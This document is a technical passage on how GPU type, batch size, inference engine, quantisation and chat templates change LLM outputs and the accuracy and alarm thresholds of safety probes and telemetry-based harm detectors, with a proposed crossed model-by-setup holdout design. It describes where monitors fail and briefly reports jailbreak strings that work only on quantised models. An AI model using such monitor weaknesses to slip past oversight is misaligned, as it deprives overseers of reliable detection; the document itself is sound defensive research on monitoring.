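*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order of additions varies on a busy server. With many requests in a batch, each GPU core can compute complete sums for its own share of them. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum between several cores and adds up the parts. Attention kernels also group their additions differently when part of the text is already in the engine's cache. For example, a kernel that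 works in blocks of 32 tokens needs four blocks for 128 tokens, but five if 80 of those tokens come from the cache and 48 are new. The arithmetic behind a user's answer therefore depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, even when the hardware and runtime stay the same.

Thinking Machines Lab asked Qwen3-235B the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with the model always choosing its most probable next token. It produced 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as Queens and eight as New York City. With *batch-invariant* kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. In a separate benchmark, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with these kernels instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference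 in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, an open-source inference engine.

Changing the hardware has similar effects. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models on twelve setups, which varied the GPU type (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (three values). Here are the standard deviations across the twelve setups in bf16, the format most servers use. AIME 2024 and MATH500 are sets of math problems.

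| Model | Accuracy, AIME 2024 (points) | Accuracy, MATH500 (points) | Response length, MATH500 (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 1.04 | 2,774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 1.59 | 4,015 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.71 | 0.83 | 53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.92 | 0.94 | 124 |

The first two are reasoning models, which write long chains of thought, so an early difference has more text in which to grow. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so a difference of 9.15 points is fewer than three problems. On MATH500, accuracy hardly changed, although more than 90% of the first model's responses differed somewhere between setups, compared with only 2.2% in fp32.

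For a classifier that reads responses, changing the runtime therefore looks much like sampling the same model a second time. Individual verdicts will change because the text has changed, but the average over many cases should stay about the same. This is an inference from Yuan and colleagues' results on mathematics problems, as they did not test a safety classifier. A team that reruns its jailbreaks on another setup may also need to relabel the responses, because an attack that failed the first time may succeed the second.

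A change in hardware or runtime can alter the input to a classifier that uses token probabilities before the text diverges. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, the model gave the word "know" a probability of 49.75% in one run and 46.64% in another, at the point where the two responses diverged. A classifier that reads only prompts is unaffected, except by rounding in its own computation.

### What the same rounding does to a probe

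Khatri's main experiment is the closest to a direct test for internals-based classifiers. It uses probes that detect spam in text messages and positive sentiment in film reviews, and covers three models, three batch sizes and the three precisions. Khatri ran each probe on the same cases in two configurations and counted how often its classification changed.

| Token the probe reads | Verdicts changed, all cases | Where the generated text matched | Where the text diverged |
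|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.08% | 0.07% | 0.11% |
| 5th generated token | 0.87% | 0.12% | 3.75% |
| 10th generated token | 1.64% | 0.13% | 7.48% |
| 20th generated token | 2.76% | 0.15% | 12.87% |

Rounding by itself changes almost nothing. Probes that read the prompt gave a different verdict in about one case in 1,300. By the 20th generated token the rate was 2.76%, and nearly all of that came from the 21% of cases in which the two runs had written different text:

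$$0.206 \times 12.87\% + 0.794 \times 0.15\% \approx 2.8\%.$$

When Khatri changed only the batch size in fp32, the text never diverged and not one of 201,960 verdicts changed.

The changes also went in both directions about equally often (6,671 against 6,813 at the 20th token), so they barely affected overall performance. The pooled AUROC changed by at most 0.0005, about a hundredth of the standard deviation between LEMON's six hallucination results, and the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate changed by at most 0.34 points. These differences are negligible for a team comparing folds, but the changed verdicts may matter to a user whose request the probe flags on one server and not on another. Khatri recommends judging probes by how many individual verdicts change rather than by overall accuracy.

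Khatri used a single software stack, batch sizes of 4 to 16 and dense models of up to 8 billion parameters, so the result doesn't prove that probes survive every change of runtime. Commercial servers use larger batches and often split a model across GPUs. The study's tasks, spam and film reviews, are also fairly easy to classify. Khatri expects safety probes to be more sensitive to runtime changes because they work at low false-positive rates on harder cases. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of the GPU. When the GPU and the precision changed together, accuracy at the end of the prompt moved by at most 0.38 points, which suggests that both effects were small unless they happened to cancel out.

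Sinha reports another result, from a task closer to safety. On a first set of 60 agent transcripts, running in bf16 on a different accelerator changed the probe's result in two borderline cases. That is 3.3%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 11.5%, so the true rate could be close to Khatri's or several times higher. Neither study compares inference engines, which differ in their kernels, caching and batching.

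### Quantisation and chat templates

*Quantisation* stores a model's weights in fewer bits, often eight or four, to save memory. It changes a model more than rounding in a different order does, because it alters the weights themselves, so a quantised model could reasonably count as a new variant. Operators usually treat quantisation as a serving decision and keep the model's name.

Probes seem to tolerate quantisation fairly well. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on original models, then applied the frozen probes to quantised versions, using the XSTest prompts. Ordinary probes lost much less from quantisation than from a small round of fine-tuning on refusals. For probes built on shared anchor prompts, the average loss from quantisation was at most 0.4 points.

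The model's behaviour may change more than the probe's accuracy does. Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026), in *Jagged Robustness*, found that Qwen3-4B complied with more unsafe requests after quantisation, while its truthfulness changed less. They also constructed attack strings that jailbroke the quantised model but were harmless against the full-precision one. A team that collected its test cases on the full-precision model would have no successful examples of such attacks, so its results would not cover them. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that compression can also make a model refuse more.

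The chat template has received less attention. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) mentions that identical open-weight models have performed differently at different providers. Differences in templates, quantisation and serving software could explain this, but the paper does not separate their effects. Khatri fed the models raw text with no template.

There is good reason to expect a new template to affect probes, because it changes the tokens that the model processes, whereas rounding only disturbs the last digits of the same computation. Many probes read the last token of the whole prompt, which usually belongs to the template. When Fomin moved a probe to that token from the last token of the user's message, the probe caught more of HarmBench but less than half as much of LLMail as before. Both positions were within one template, so the result doesn't measure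 the effect of a new one, but it does suggest that a probe can be very sensitive to what surrounds the user's text.

### Simulated drift and real runtime changes

In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested how shifted activations affect a toxicity classifier. They took embeddings of 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and trained a logistic regression to recognise the toxic ones. Each embedding was the activation vector at the comment's last token. They then added random noise to the test embeddings without retraining the classifier. At a noise level of σ = 0.02, which they describe as a rotation of about 1°, its AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, the level of chance. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, so an operator who monitored confidence might not have noticed the failure.

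If a new GPU or inference engine moved activations that far, a result from one setup would tell us nothing about any other. But the noise is much larger than it sounds. Sahoo and colleagues scale each embedding *z* to length 1 and replace it with

$$z' = \frac{z + \varepsilon}{\lVert z + \varepsilon \rVert}, \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I_d).$$

Every coordinate gets its own noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. With *d* = 896 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about

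$$\sigma\sqrt{d} = 0.02 \times \sqrt{896} \approx 0.60,$$

which is 60% of the length of the embedding. Random noise in that many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the embedding, so the angle is about arctan 0.60, or 31°. A rotation of about 1° would need noise with a *total* length of 0.02, thirty times less.

Khatri measured shifts in the same unit, as a fraction of the activation vector's length.

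| Change | Size of shift | Effect on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| New batch size in bf16 (Khatri) | 0.005–0.013 | 0.0005 at most |
| Simulated noise, σ = 0.01 (Sahoo and colleagues) | 0.30 | Less than a 5% drop |
| Simulated noise, σ = 0.02 (Sahoo and colleagues) | 0.60 | From 0.85 to 0.50 |

The noise that destroyed the classifier's performance was 46 to 120 times as large as the shifts caused by changing the batch size. Even the noise that Sahoo and colleagues found fairly harmless was more than 20 times as large as those shifts. These ratios are rough because the models and tasks differ, but no plausible correction would make the shifts as large as the noise.

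Simulated noise also differs from rounding noise in being equally strong in every direction. Khatri found that rounding noise is strongest in the directions where activations vary most, so it doesn't avoid the directions that a probe uses. However, it doesn't push activations steadily one way as batch size grows. Activations moved about as far between batch sizes of 4 and 16 as between 4 and 8 or between 8 and 16, as one would expect if each batch size produces its own independent noise. With a steady push, the first distance would have been about the sum of the other two.

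Sahoo and colleagues also tried adding one fixed vector σ*v* to every embedding, with *v* of length 1. Here σ = 0.02 really does mean a shift of about 1°. Before rescaling, a linear classifier with weights *w* and offset *b* then gives

$$w^{\top}(z + \sigma v) + b = (w^{\top}z + b) + \sigma\, w^{\top}v.$$

The last term is the same for every comment, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and rescaling to length 1 should change the ranking only slightly. The AUROC should therefore barely change, although the number of alarms might. Yet every type of drift reportedly lowered the AUROC to between 0.46 and 0.52 at the largest magnitude. That result is hard to reconcile with the formula, and someone should replicate it before relying on it.

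They set out to study model updates rather than runtime changes, and they acknowledge that their noise may not resemble real updates. Their claim that instruction tuning makes toxic text harder to separate has a more basic problem, because the base model in that comparison has 0.6 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned one has 4 billion. Size and tuning therefore changed together, as model and GPU do in the table above.

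Rounding does cause large shifts in practice when it leads a model to write a different word. In Khatri's data, the activations in an early layer then differed by roughly their own length, which is more than the simulated noise that reduced the toxicity classifier to chance. Yet probe accuracy on the diverged text differed by only 0.05 to 0.17 points on average. The model normally produces activations like those for the different word, and a probe can have learned to classify them. An embedding with random noise in all 896 coordinates probably resembles nothing in the training data.

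## Adding hardware and runtime to the holdout

To test how well a classifier works on a different machine, a team can run several models on several serving setups and hold out a model and a setup at the same time. This *crossed design* separates four cases: neither the model nor the setup is new to the classifier, only the model is new, only the setup is new, or both are new.

### Four models on three setups

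This example uses one model from each family in the invented pool: Aster-8B, Birch-7B, Cedar-12B and Dune-9B. The team has three setups: an A100 GPU with SGLang, the same A100 with vLLM (another open-source inference engine), and an L40S GPU with vLLM. Sending the same prompts through every model on every setup takes 4 × 3 = 12 runs.

In one fold, the team holds out Dune-9B and the L40S. The twelve runs then fall into four cells:

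| | A100, vLLM | A100, SGLang | L40S, vLLM (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aster-8B | Both known | Both known | New setup |
| Birch-7B | Both known | Both known | New setup |
| Cedar-12B | Both known | Both known | New setup |
| Dune-9B (held out) | New model | New model | Both new |

The classifier is trained on the six "both known" runs and scored on all twelve, using prompts held out from training. The full procedure extends the one for a single setup. *D*<sub>k,h,q</sub> is the set of cases from model *k* on setup *h* and prompt block *q*.

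1. Run every prompt through every model on every setup. Repeat one of the runs with nothing changed, to see how much the scores vary by themselves.
2. If the labels describe responses, label the responses from each setup separately, because the text may differ.
3. Choose a model *m*, a setup *s* and a prompt block *q* to hold out. If *m* has relatives in the pool, remove them too, as strictly as the claim requires. With *g* as the group removed, the training pool is

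$$T_{g,s,q} = \bigcup_{k \notin g,\; h \neq s,\; r \neq q} D_{k,h,r}.$$

4. Sample from this pool so that every pairing of model and setup has the same harm rate, and train one classifier.
5. Score it on block *q* in all four cells, separately for each pairing.
6. Repeat for every combination of model, setup and block, and average each cell over the whole rotation.

Step 4 matters because a classifier can learn to recognise the setup, not only the model. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a classifier that identified the GPU, the inference engine and the attention software from prompts and responses alone. The classifier made no errors when the models always chose their most probable next token.

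Four models and three setups give 12 folds, and five prompt blocks bring the number of classifiers to 60. Choosing among 20 settings with an inner rotation over the models raises that number to 3,660. If the inner rounds also leave out a setup, the total is 7,260, and each inner classifier trains on only two models and one setup.

Over the full rotation, each of the twelve pairings counts equally in each cell's average. A pairing appears six times as "both known", three times as "new setup", twice as "new model" and once as "both new". The cell averages therefore cover the same models on the same machines. All four results within a fold also come from one classifier, so differences in the amount of training data can't explain the gaps between them.

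A held-out setup can also share its GPU or engine with setups in the training data. Holding out the L40S tests a new GPU with a known engine, and holding out SGLang tests a new engine on a known GPU. When the team holds out the A100 with vLLM, the training data still contains the A100 (with SGLang) and vLLM (on the L40S), so only the combination is new. A good result there is weak evidence that the classifier will work on a machine where both the GPU and the engine are new. The team should report the results for each held-out setup as well as the average.

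The twelve "both new" results are also not twelve independent observations, because they come from only four models and three setups. If τ<sub>u</sub>², τ<sub>v</sub>² and τ<sub>w</sub>² are the variances of the model effect, the setup effect and their interaction, and *s*² is again the error variance within a fold, the variance of the average over *K* models and *H* setups is

$$\frac{\tau_u^2}{K} + \frac{\tau_v^2}{H} + \frac{\tau_w^2 + s^2}{KH},$$

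before allowing for the overlap between training sets. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.05 for models and 0.02 for each of the other three. The standard error is then 0.029, whereas treating the results as independent would give 0.018. Doubling the number of models would lower it to 0.022, and doubling the number of setups only to 0.027. For a telemetry-based classifier, the setup effect may be the larger of the two, and then extra setups would help more.

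### A cheaper version

A team that can't do twelve runs can run all four models on one setup and repeat two of them on a second, which takes six runs. It trains only on the first setup, holding out each of the four models in turn.

Suppose it repeats Aster-8B and Dune-9B on the L40S. When Dune-9B is held out, its score on the A100 fills the "new model" cell, its score on the L40S fills the "both new" cell, and Aster-8B's score on the L40S fills the "new setup" cell. Holding out Aster-8B works the same way with the roles swapped. The folds for Birch-7B and Cedar-12B add results for new models and for new setups, but none where both are new.

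This gives only two "both new" results, but each has a close comparison, because the same classifier scores the same model on the same prompts in both setups. The model's own difficulty therefore cancels out. If moving to the L40S lowers the classifier's performance by 0.01 on Aster-8B and 0.09 on Dune-9B, the drop probably depends on the model, and the team should repeat the test with more models. The two models should ideally differ as much as possible, such as a dense one and a hybrid, because their computations rely on different kernels.

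Training the classifier on one setup and testing it on a second takes fewer resources, but it has two drawbacks. It doesn't test transfer in the other direction. Also, because the classifier has seen only one setup in training, a poor result may mean that it needs more varied training data rather than that the second setup is inherently hard.

Six runs will often be enough to test a text classifier or a probe, since rounding changes barely affected the average accuracy of Khatri's probes. A telemetry-based classifier needs the full grid.

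### What the four scores mean

Suppose the AUROC averages 0.90 when both model and setup are known. These are some of the patterns that the other cells could show:

| New model | New setup | Both new | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.88 | The classifier carries over to models and setups like those tested |
| 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.74 | New models are the problem, so the team needs more model families or a new fit for each model |
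| 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.74 | New setups are the problem, so the team needs training data from more machines or a new fit for each setup |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.70 | Both changes hurt, and the losses add up |
| 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.65 | The classifier copes with either change but not with both |

If the "both known" score is itself low, the classifier has trouble with new prompts, and the team should fix that before considering transfer.

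The last row is the dangerous one. A rotation over models on one setup would give 0.88, a rotation over setups with known models would also give 0.88, and neither would warn of the 0.65. To look for this pattern, the team can compare the "both new" score with the score it would expect if the two losses simply added up:

$$R_{\text{expected}} = R_{\text{new model}} + R_{\text{new setup}} - R_{\text{both known}}.$$

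In the last row, the expected score is 0.88 + 0.88 − 0.90 = 0.86, so the combination lowers the score by a further 0.21. The expected score depends somewhat on the scale. With 0.90 for both known, 0.80 for a new model and 0.86 for a new setup, it is 0.76 by plain addition and 0.73 on the log-odds scale. An observed score of 0.74 would fall between the two, so the team couldn't conclude from it that the combination has an effect of its own.

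The extra loss is also noisy because it combines four estimates. If the estimates are independent and each has a standard error of 0.02, the extra loss has a standard error of 0.04.

### An earlier lesson from side-channel attacks

Researchers studying side-channel attacks have encountered a situation similar to the one in that last row. These attacks recover a secret encryption key from physical traces of a chip's work, such as its power draw. The attacker trains a classifier on a copy of the target device with a known key, then applies the classifier to the target. But many published studies used the same device for both training and attack.

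Bhasin, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2020), in *Mind the Portability*, tested what happens with separate devices. They recorded the power draw of four copies of a microcontroller board while it encrypted data with one of three keys. They then counted how many traces from the target an attacker needed to identify the key. The best methods were neural networks that read all 600 points of each trace, and they gave these results:

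| | Same key as in training | New key |
|---|---|---|
| Same board as in training | Up to 3 traces | 3 traces |
| New board | 7 or more | Just over 60 |

Changing only the key made no difference and changing only the board added about four traces, but changing both added nearly 60. They conclude that the combined effect of the two changes is "much larger than their sum". They used an old type of chip whose copies vary little, so the effect could well be worse on newer chips.

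The study's cells aren't balanced as they would be in a full rotation. Six of the eight tests with a new board and a new key used the fourth board, which appeared in neither of the tests that changed one thing at a time. Part of the jump to 60 may be due to that board. The study supports testing the combination, but an encryption key is very different from a language model, so it isn't a basis for predicting how large the effect will be for a safety classifier.

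Bhasin and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how attackers choose their settings. Attackers can't tell from the training device's validation data that a classifier has overfitted to that device. Bhasin and colleagues report that a method designed around several devices removed the loss. For a telemetry-based classifier, this is a good argument for leaving out a setup in the inner rounds as well, despite the extra work.

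### Harm detection from GPU activity

No published test of a content-safety classifier appears to hold out both the monitored model and the serving setup. The closest data come from RouteScan, Lv and colleagues' thread-counting system for mixture-of-experts models.

Lv and colleagues ran four models on two NVIDIA cards, the RTX A6000 and the RTX 5880, which makes a complete grid of eight pairings. For each pairing they held out one dataset of harmful prompts at a time. Each harmless prompt was a copy of a harmful one with the dangerous words replaced. All 32 AUROCs were above 0.91. Averaging over the four held-out datasets gives:

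| Model | A6000, mean | A6000, lowest | RTX 5880, mean | RTX 5880, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0.985 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 0.982 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 0.973 | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.950 |
| OLMoE | 0.965 | 0.919 | 0.977 | 0.934 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.974 | 0.928 | 0.975 | 0.927 |

Changing the GPU shifts a model's average by at most 0.011, and not always in the same direction. The held-out dataset matters more. On the A6000, OLMoE scored 0.991 on AdvBench and 0.919 on CatHarmfulQA, which was the hardest dataset for seven of the eight pairings.

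Lv and colleagues fitted a separate detector for each pairing, with its own features and calibration, and they report no test of a detector on a GPU or model other than the one it was fitted on. The two GPU columns are therefore not evidence of transfer, and all 32 results belong in the "both known" cell of the crossed design. They show that thread counts carry a signal of harm on both GPUs, but a detector fitted on one might still fail on the other.

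There are reasons to expect it to work for the same model. The model's router determines how many tokens each expert gets, and the GPU has little effect on this beyond rounding. When Lv and colleagues checked OLMoE on the RTX 5880, the number of threads rose linearly with the number of tokens. They also convert the counts into shares of each layer's total, which cancels any constant factor between cards. A new inference engine may be a bigger risk than a new GPU, because some engines merge all experts' work into a single kernel, which could hide the separate counts.

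They could test transfer between GPUs without collecting more data. Training on data from one GPU and scoring on data from the other, in both directions for four models, would give eight results in the "new setup" cell.

Moving a detector between models is harder, because their expert loads don't line up. But RouteScan's four summary statistics per layer don't depend on the order or number of experts. One of them is the effective number of experts in use, as a fraction of the total. For shares *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>E</sub> of the layer's load, it is

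$$\frac{1}{E}\exp\!\left(-\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e \ln p_e\right).$$

If four experts take 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the load, the effective number is about 2.6, or 64% of the total. A detector could use only these features and match layers by relative depth, as some activation-based methods do. It would probably be less accurate, since RouteScan relies mainly on the individual expert loads and uses the layer statistics only as a supplement.

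### Recognising training on an unfamiliar GPU

Better evidence on new hardware comes from a different task. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari trained a classifier to distinguish training machine-learning models from other work, such as running finished models, mining cryptocurrency or rendering video. This task differs from content safety in that training a model takes about three times as much computation per token as running it, whereas harmful and harmless prompts put much the same load on a GPU.

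The classifier is a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It reads nine counters once a second on nine GPU models. These are its accuracies on ordinary workloads:

| GPU | Generation | Trained on other runs from the same GPU | Trained on the other eight GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 40GB | Ampere | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| A100 80GB | Ampere | 100.00% | 100.00% |
| H100 80GB | Hopper | 99.43% | 100.00% |
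| H100 NVL | Hopper | 99.52% | 100.00% |
| H200 | Hopper | 99.73% | 100.00% |
| B200 | Blackwell | 99.55% | 99.80% |
| RTX 5090 | Blackwell | 97.57% | 100.00% |
| RTX 5080 | Blackwell | 99.93% | 100.00% |
| RTX 4050 Laptop | Ada Lovelace | 95.14% | 100.00% |

For the B200, the paper's text gives 99.4% instead of 99.80%, which hardly affects the conclusion.

A classifier trained on eight other GPUs usually did better on the held-out GPU than one trained only on that GPU. The eight GPUs together supply far more examples, and the held-out GPU often ran the same programs as the others. The last column therefore shows accuracy on a new setup with mostly known workloads. When Rahman and Tajdari held out workloads instead, average accuracy was 97.6%. They did not hold out a workload and a GPU together.

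For most of the held-out GPUs, the training data also included a closely related GPU. For example, the classifier tested on the 40GB A100 had trained on the 80GB version. The exception is the laptop card, which was the only GPU of its generation, and the classifier tested on it still reached 100%.

Results were much worse when the training data came from a single GPU. Transfer between data-centre GPUs stayed above 90%, but classifiers trained on a consumer card often fell below 50% on data-centre GPUs, which is worse than chance. This is probably because many features are absolute levels, such as power in watts and memory in megabytes. The laptop card has 6 GB of memory and the B200 has 192 GB, so a reading that indicates heavy use on the laptop card is a small fraction of the B200's memory. For their final system, Rahman and Tajdari removed those levels from the step that distinguishes training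 a model from running one.

The contrast suggests a risk in the six-run version of the crossed design, which also trains on one setup. If Rahman and Tajdari had owned only an RTX 5080 and an H100, they might have concluded that telemetry doesn't carry over to new hardware, even though a more varied training set would have solved the problem.

### Holding out GPUs and language models separately

Fadel Argerich, Fürst and Patiño-Martínez (2026), in *WattGPU*, compared the cost of a new GPU with the cost of a new language model on the same data. They predicted how much power a GPU draws while running a language model, and how long it takes to produce each token, using only published specifications of both. Their data cover 42 dense models and eight server GPUs. "Offline" means a large batch of requests processed at full speed, and "server" means requests arriving at random times. The figures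 are median errors as a percentage of the true value:

| Prediction | Known GPU and model, new pairing | New language model | New GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, offline | 1.6% | 2.0% | 3.4% |
| Power, server | 5.5% | 6.7% | 13.5% |
| Time per token, offline | 12.8% | 15.6% | 24.9% |
| Time per token, server | 4.9% | 5.6% | 8.5% |

In every row, a new GPU adds at least four times as much error as a new language model. For server power, a new GPU adds 8.0 points, compared with 1.2 for a new language model.

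This doesn't mean that hardware is inherently harder to generalise across, because leaving out one of eight GPUs removes an eighth of the hardware, while leaving out one of 42 language models removes about 2% of the models and usually leaves similar ones behind. The errors on new GPUs and new language models are probably a little too low, because Fadel Argerich and colleagues chose their features by performance on the held-out GPUs and models. They too have no test that pairs a new GPU with a new language model.

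They observed that in offline use, most GPUs ran close to their maximum power whichever language model was running. If a power reading barely distinguishes a small model from a large one, a classifier that reads power is unlikely to distinguish a harmful prompt from a harmless one. The comparison covers only average power, so changes in power over time could still carry more information.

*Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* studies such patterns and includes a small "new model" test on a single GPU. Its verifier learns what one kind of workload looks like and measures how far other traces are from it. When fitted only on power traces from Llama training runs, it placed Qwen training runs close to them. Traces from running language models and from training an image classifier were further away. BERT, an older kind of language model that learns by filling in missing words, was nearer the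 boundary.

Llama and Qwen are both dense transformers that learn by predicting the next token, so the new family was fairly similar in design. Running the same Llama-fitted verifier on Qwen traces from a second GPU would test a new model family and a new GPU together, which none of these studies did.

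## Setting an alarm threshold for a model not seen before

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which don't depend on a threshold. An alarm needs one, and a threshold set on other models can be wrong for a new model even when the ranking is intact, as the earlier example of halved scores showed.

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of them, and a threshold of 2.326 flags 1%. On a new model, every score is higher by δ. If α is the intended false-positive rate and *z*<sub>1−α</sub> is the threshold that gives it, the actual rate becomes

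$$\text{FPR} = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha} - \delta\right),$$

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. With a shift of half a standard deviation, the 5% rate becomes 12.6% and the 1% rate becomes 3.4%. Stricter thresholds suffer a larger relative increase, so a rate of 0.1% would rise almost fivefold, to 0.48%.

A shift can also go the other way. If harmful cases have scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, the threshold of 2.326 gives these results:

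| Shift in all scores | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.92 | 0.24% | 20% |
| None | 0.92 | 1.0% | 37% |
| +0.5 | 0.92 | 3.4% | 57% |

Users will complain about an upward shift, but a downward shift is easier to overlook because its only symptom is that the classifier misses almost half the attacks it used to catch.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports something like the upward shift. Its probes had roughly the same AUROC on the distilled models as on their base models. But at the default threshold, they flagged 38–68% of harmless but alarming-sounding OR-Bench prompts on the distilled models, up from 29–42% on the base models. Each distilled model had the same architecture and tokeniser as its base model, so the shift could well be larger for a model from another family.

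Changing the threshold can't fix a classifier whose scores no longer separate harmful cases from harmless ones. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) reports an example of this, although the benchmark changed rather than the model. A threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless cases flagged up to 79.5% of them on the new benchmark. The AUROC there was 0.48–0.67, compared with 0.80–0.98 for probes trained on that benchmark, so no threshold would have worked well.

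Partial damage to the ranking is harder to spot. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied frozen probes to quantised and fine-tuned versions of two models. For probes that detect harmful prompts, the median AUROC fell by only 2.4 points, but the median share of harmful prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 points. Measuring detection at a fixed false-positive rate normally means resetting the threshold for each version, so recalibration alone would probably not have recovered those 10 points.

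### Where the threshold can come from

| Source of the threshold | Data needed from the new model | Fair description | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled scores from earlier models | None | Zero-shot | Scores have shifted |
| Unlabelled traffic presumed harmless | Requests | Label-free, but not zero-shot | Harmful requests push the threshold up |
| Labelled cases | Requests and labels | Calibrated on a stated number of labels | The cases don't resemble live traffic |

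"Zero-shot" should mean that the team used nothing from the new model. Bakker and Louizos say their anchor-based probes need no *labelled* data from the new model. This is more exact than "zero-shot" because the new model must first process the anchor prompts. That step makes it possible to compute scores but does not set a threshold.

Before the new model has processed anything, the only option is to use a threshold set on pooled scores from known models. The pooled false-alarm rate can hide large differences even among those known models. If scores on harmless examples average 0 on one model and 1 on another, both with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold that flags 5% of harmless examples overall flags 1% on the first model and 9% on the second.

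A cautious team can calculate a separate threshold for each known model and use the highest for the new one. With six known models, the chance that the new one needs an even higher threshold is 14%, by the same reasoning and assumptions as for the worst fold. Using the highest threshold lowers detection on models that didn't need one so high. The scores used to calculate each threshold should come from inner rounds in which the classifier had not trained on that model, because classifiers tend to give unusually low scores to harmless cases they have trained on.

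To recalibrate on unlabelled traffic, the team scores a batch of requests to the new model and sets the threshold so that it flags the top 1%. If the requests are independent and all harmless, and the threshold is the *k*-th highest of *n* scores, the true false-positive rate follows a Beta(*k*, *n* + 1 − *k*) distribution. For a 1% target, this gives:

| Harmless requests | Threshold | 95% range for the true rate |
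|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2nd-highest score | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| 1,000 | 10th-highest score | 0.5% to 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 100th-highest score | 0.8% to 1.2% |

About 1,000 requests is therefore a reasonable minimum, and more are needed if many come from the same few users. A team that only needs 95% confidence that the rate is *at most* 1% can use 299 requests and put the threshold just above the highest score. The expected rate is then about 0.33%, so the classifier will catch fewer attacks than it would at a rate of 1%.

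In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) reset a probe's threshold with 100 harmless prompts after fine-tuning had changed the model. They aimed for a false-positive rate of 5% and got rates of 4–9%. With so few prompts, chance alone could produce that spread.

Harmful requests in the batch make the threshold too high. If a share *c* of the batch is harmful, flagging the top α of all requests means that

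$$\alpha = (1-c)\,\text{FPR} + c\,\text{TPR}.$$

In the example above, a batch with 2% harmful requests raises the threshold from 2.33 to 2.60. This lowers the false-positive rate to about 0.5%, but it also lowers the true-positive rate from 37% to 27%. With 5% harmful requests, the true-positive rate falls to 17%. Even with a perfect ranking, the classifier can catch at most α/*c* of the harmful requests, which is half of them for a 1% target and 2% contamination.

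If the classifier detects harmful responses, contamination also varies by model, so a team can't assume that the new model's level will match that of the old ones. In Bakker and Louizos's BeaverTails test, Llama Guard classified 2.0% of Qwen2.5-3B's answers as unsafe, compared with 12.2% of Mistral-7B's.

Labels solve this problem, and sometimes the team already has them. If the labels describe prompts, the team can run its existing harmless prompts through the new model and set the threshold on those scores. Otherwise, the most useful requests to label are those with the highest scores. Suppose the team scores 10,000 requests, labels the top 100 and finds that 40 are harmful. A threshold that flags those 100 requests flags 60 harmless ones, or about 0.6%. To reach a 1% false alarm rate, the team can keep labeling down the list until it has found 100 harmless requests. This takes perhaps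 150 labels instead of 10,000.

Measuring the true-positive rate is harder because random traffic contains few attacks. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a labeled sample of 10,000 will contain about ten harmful requests. The team has to bring in attacks from elsewhere, and the measured rate then depends on which ones it picks. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. The team should measure performance on cases it didn't use to set the threshold.

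### Thresholds set on curated prompts

Curated harmless prompts avoid contamination, but they may be much easier to classify than real users' prompts. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues measured the effect in *Beyond AUROC* (2026) for four detectors, four chat models and twelve families of jailbreaks.

All four detectors read the monitored model's internals. MTK compares a prompt, layer by layer, with 1,600 harmless and malicious reference prompts. GradSafe compares gradients, which describe how the model's weights would change if it trained on the prompt. HiddenDetect checks the activations for signs of refusal. The fourth detector is a linear probe. Tehabsim and colleagues also included a text-only baseline that flags improbable wording.

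They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts, using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied it to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had written. These are the false-positive rates:

| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
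| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Improbable wording | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

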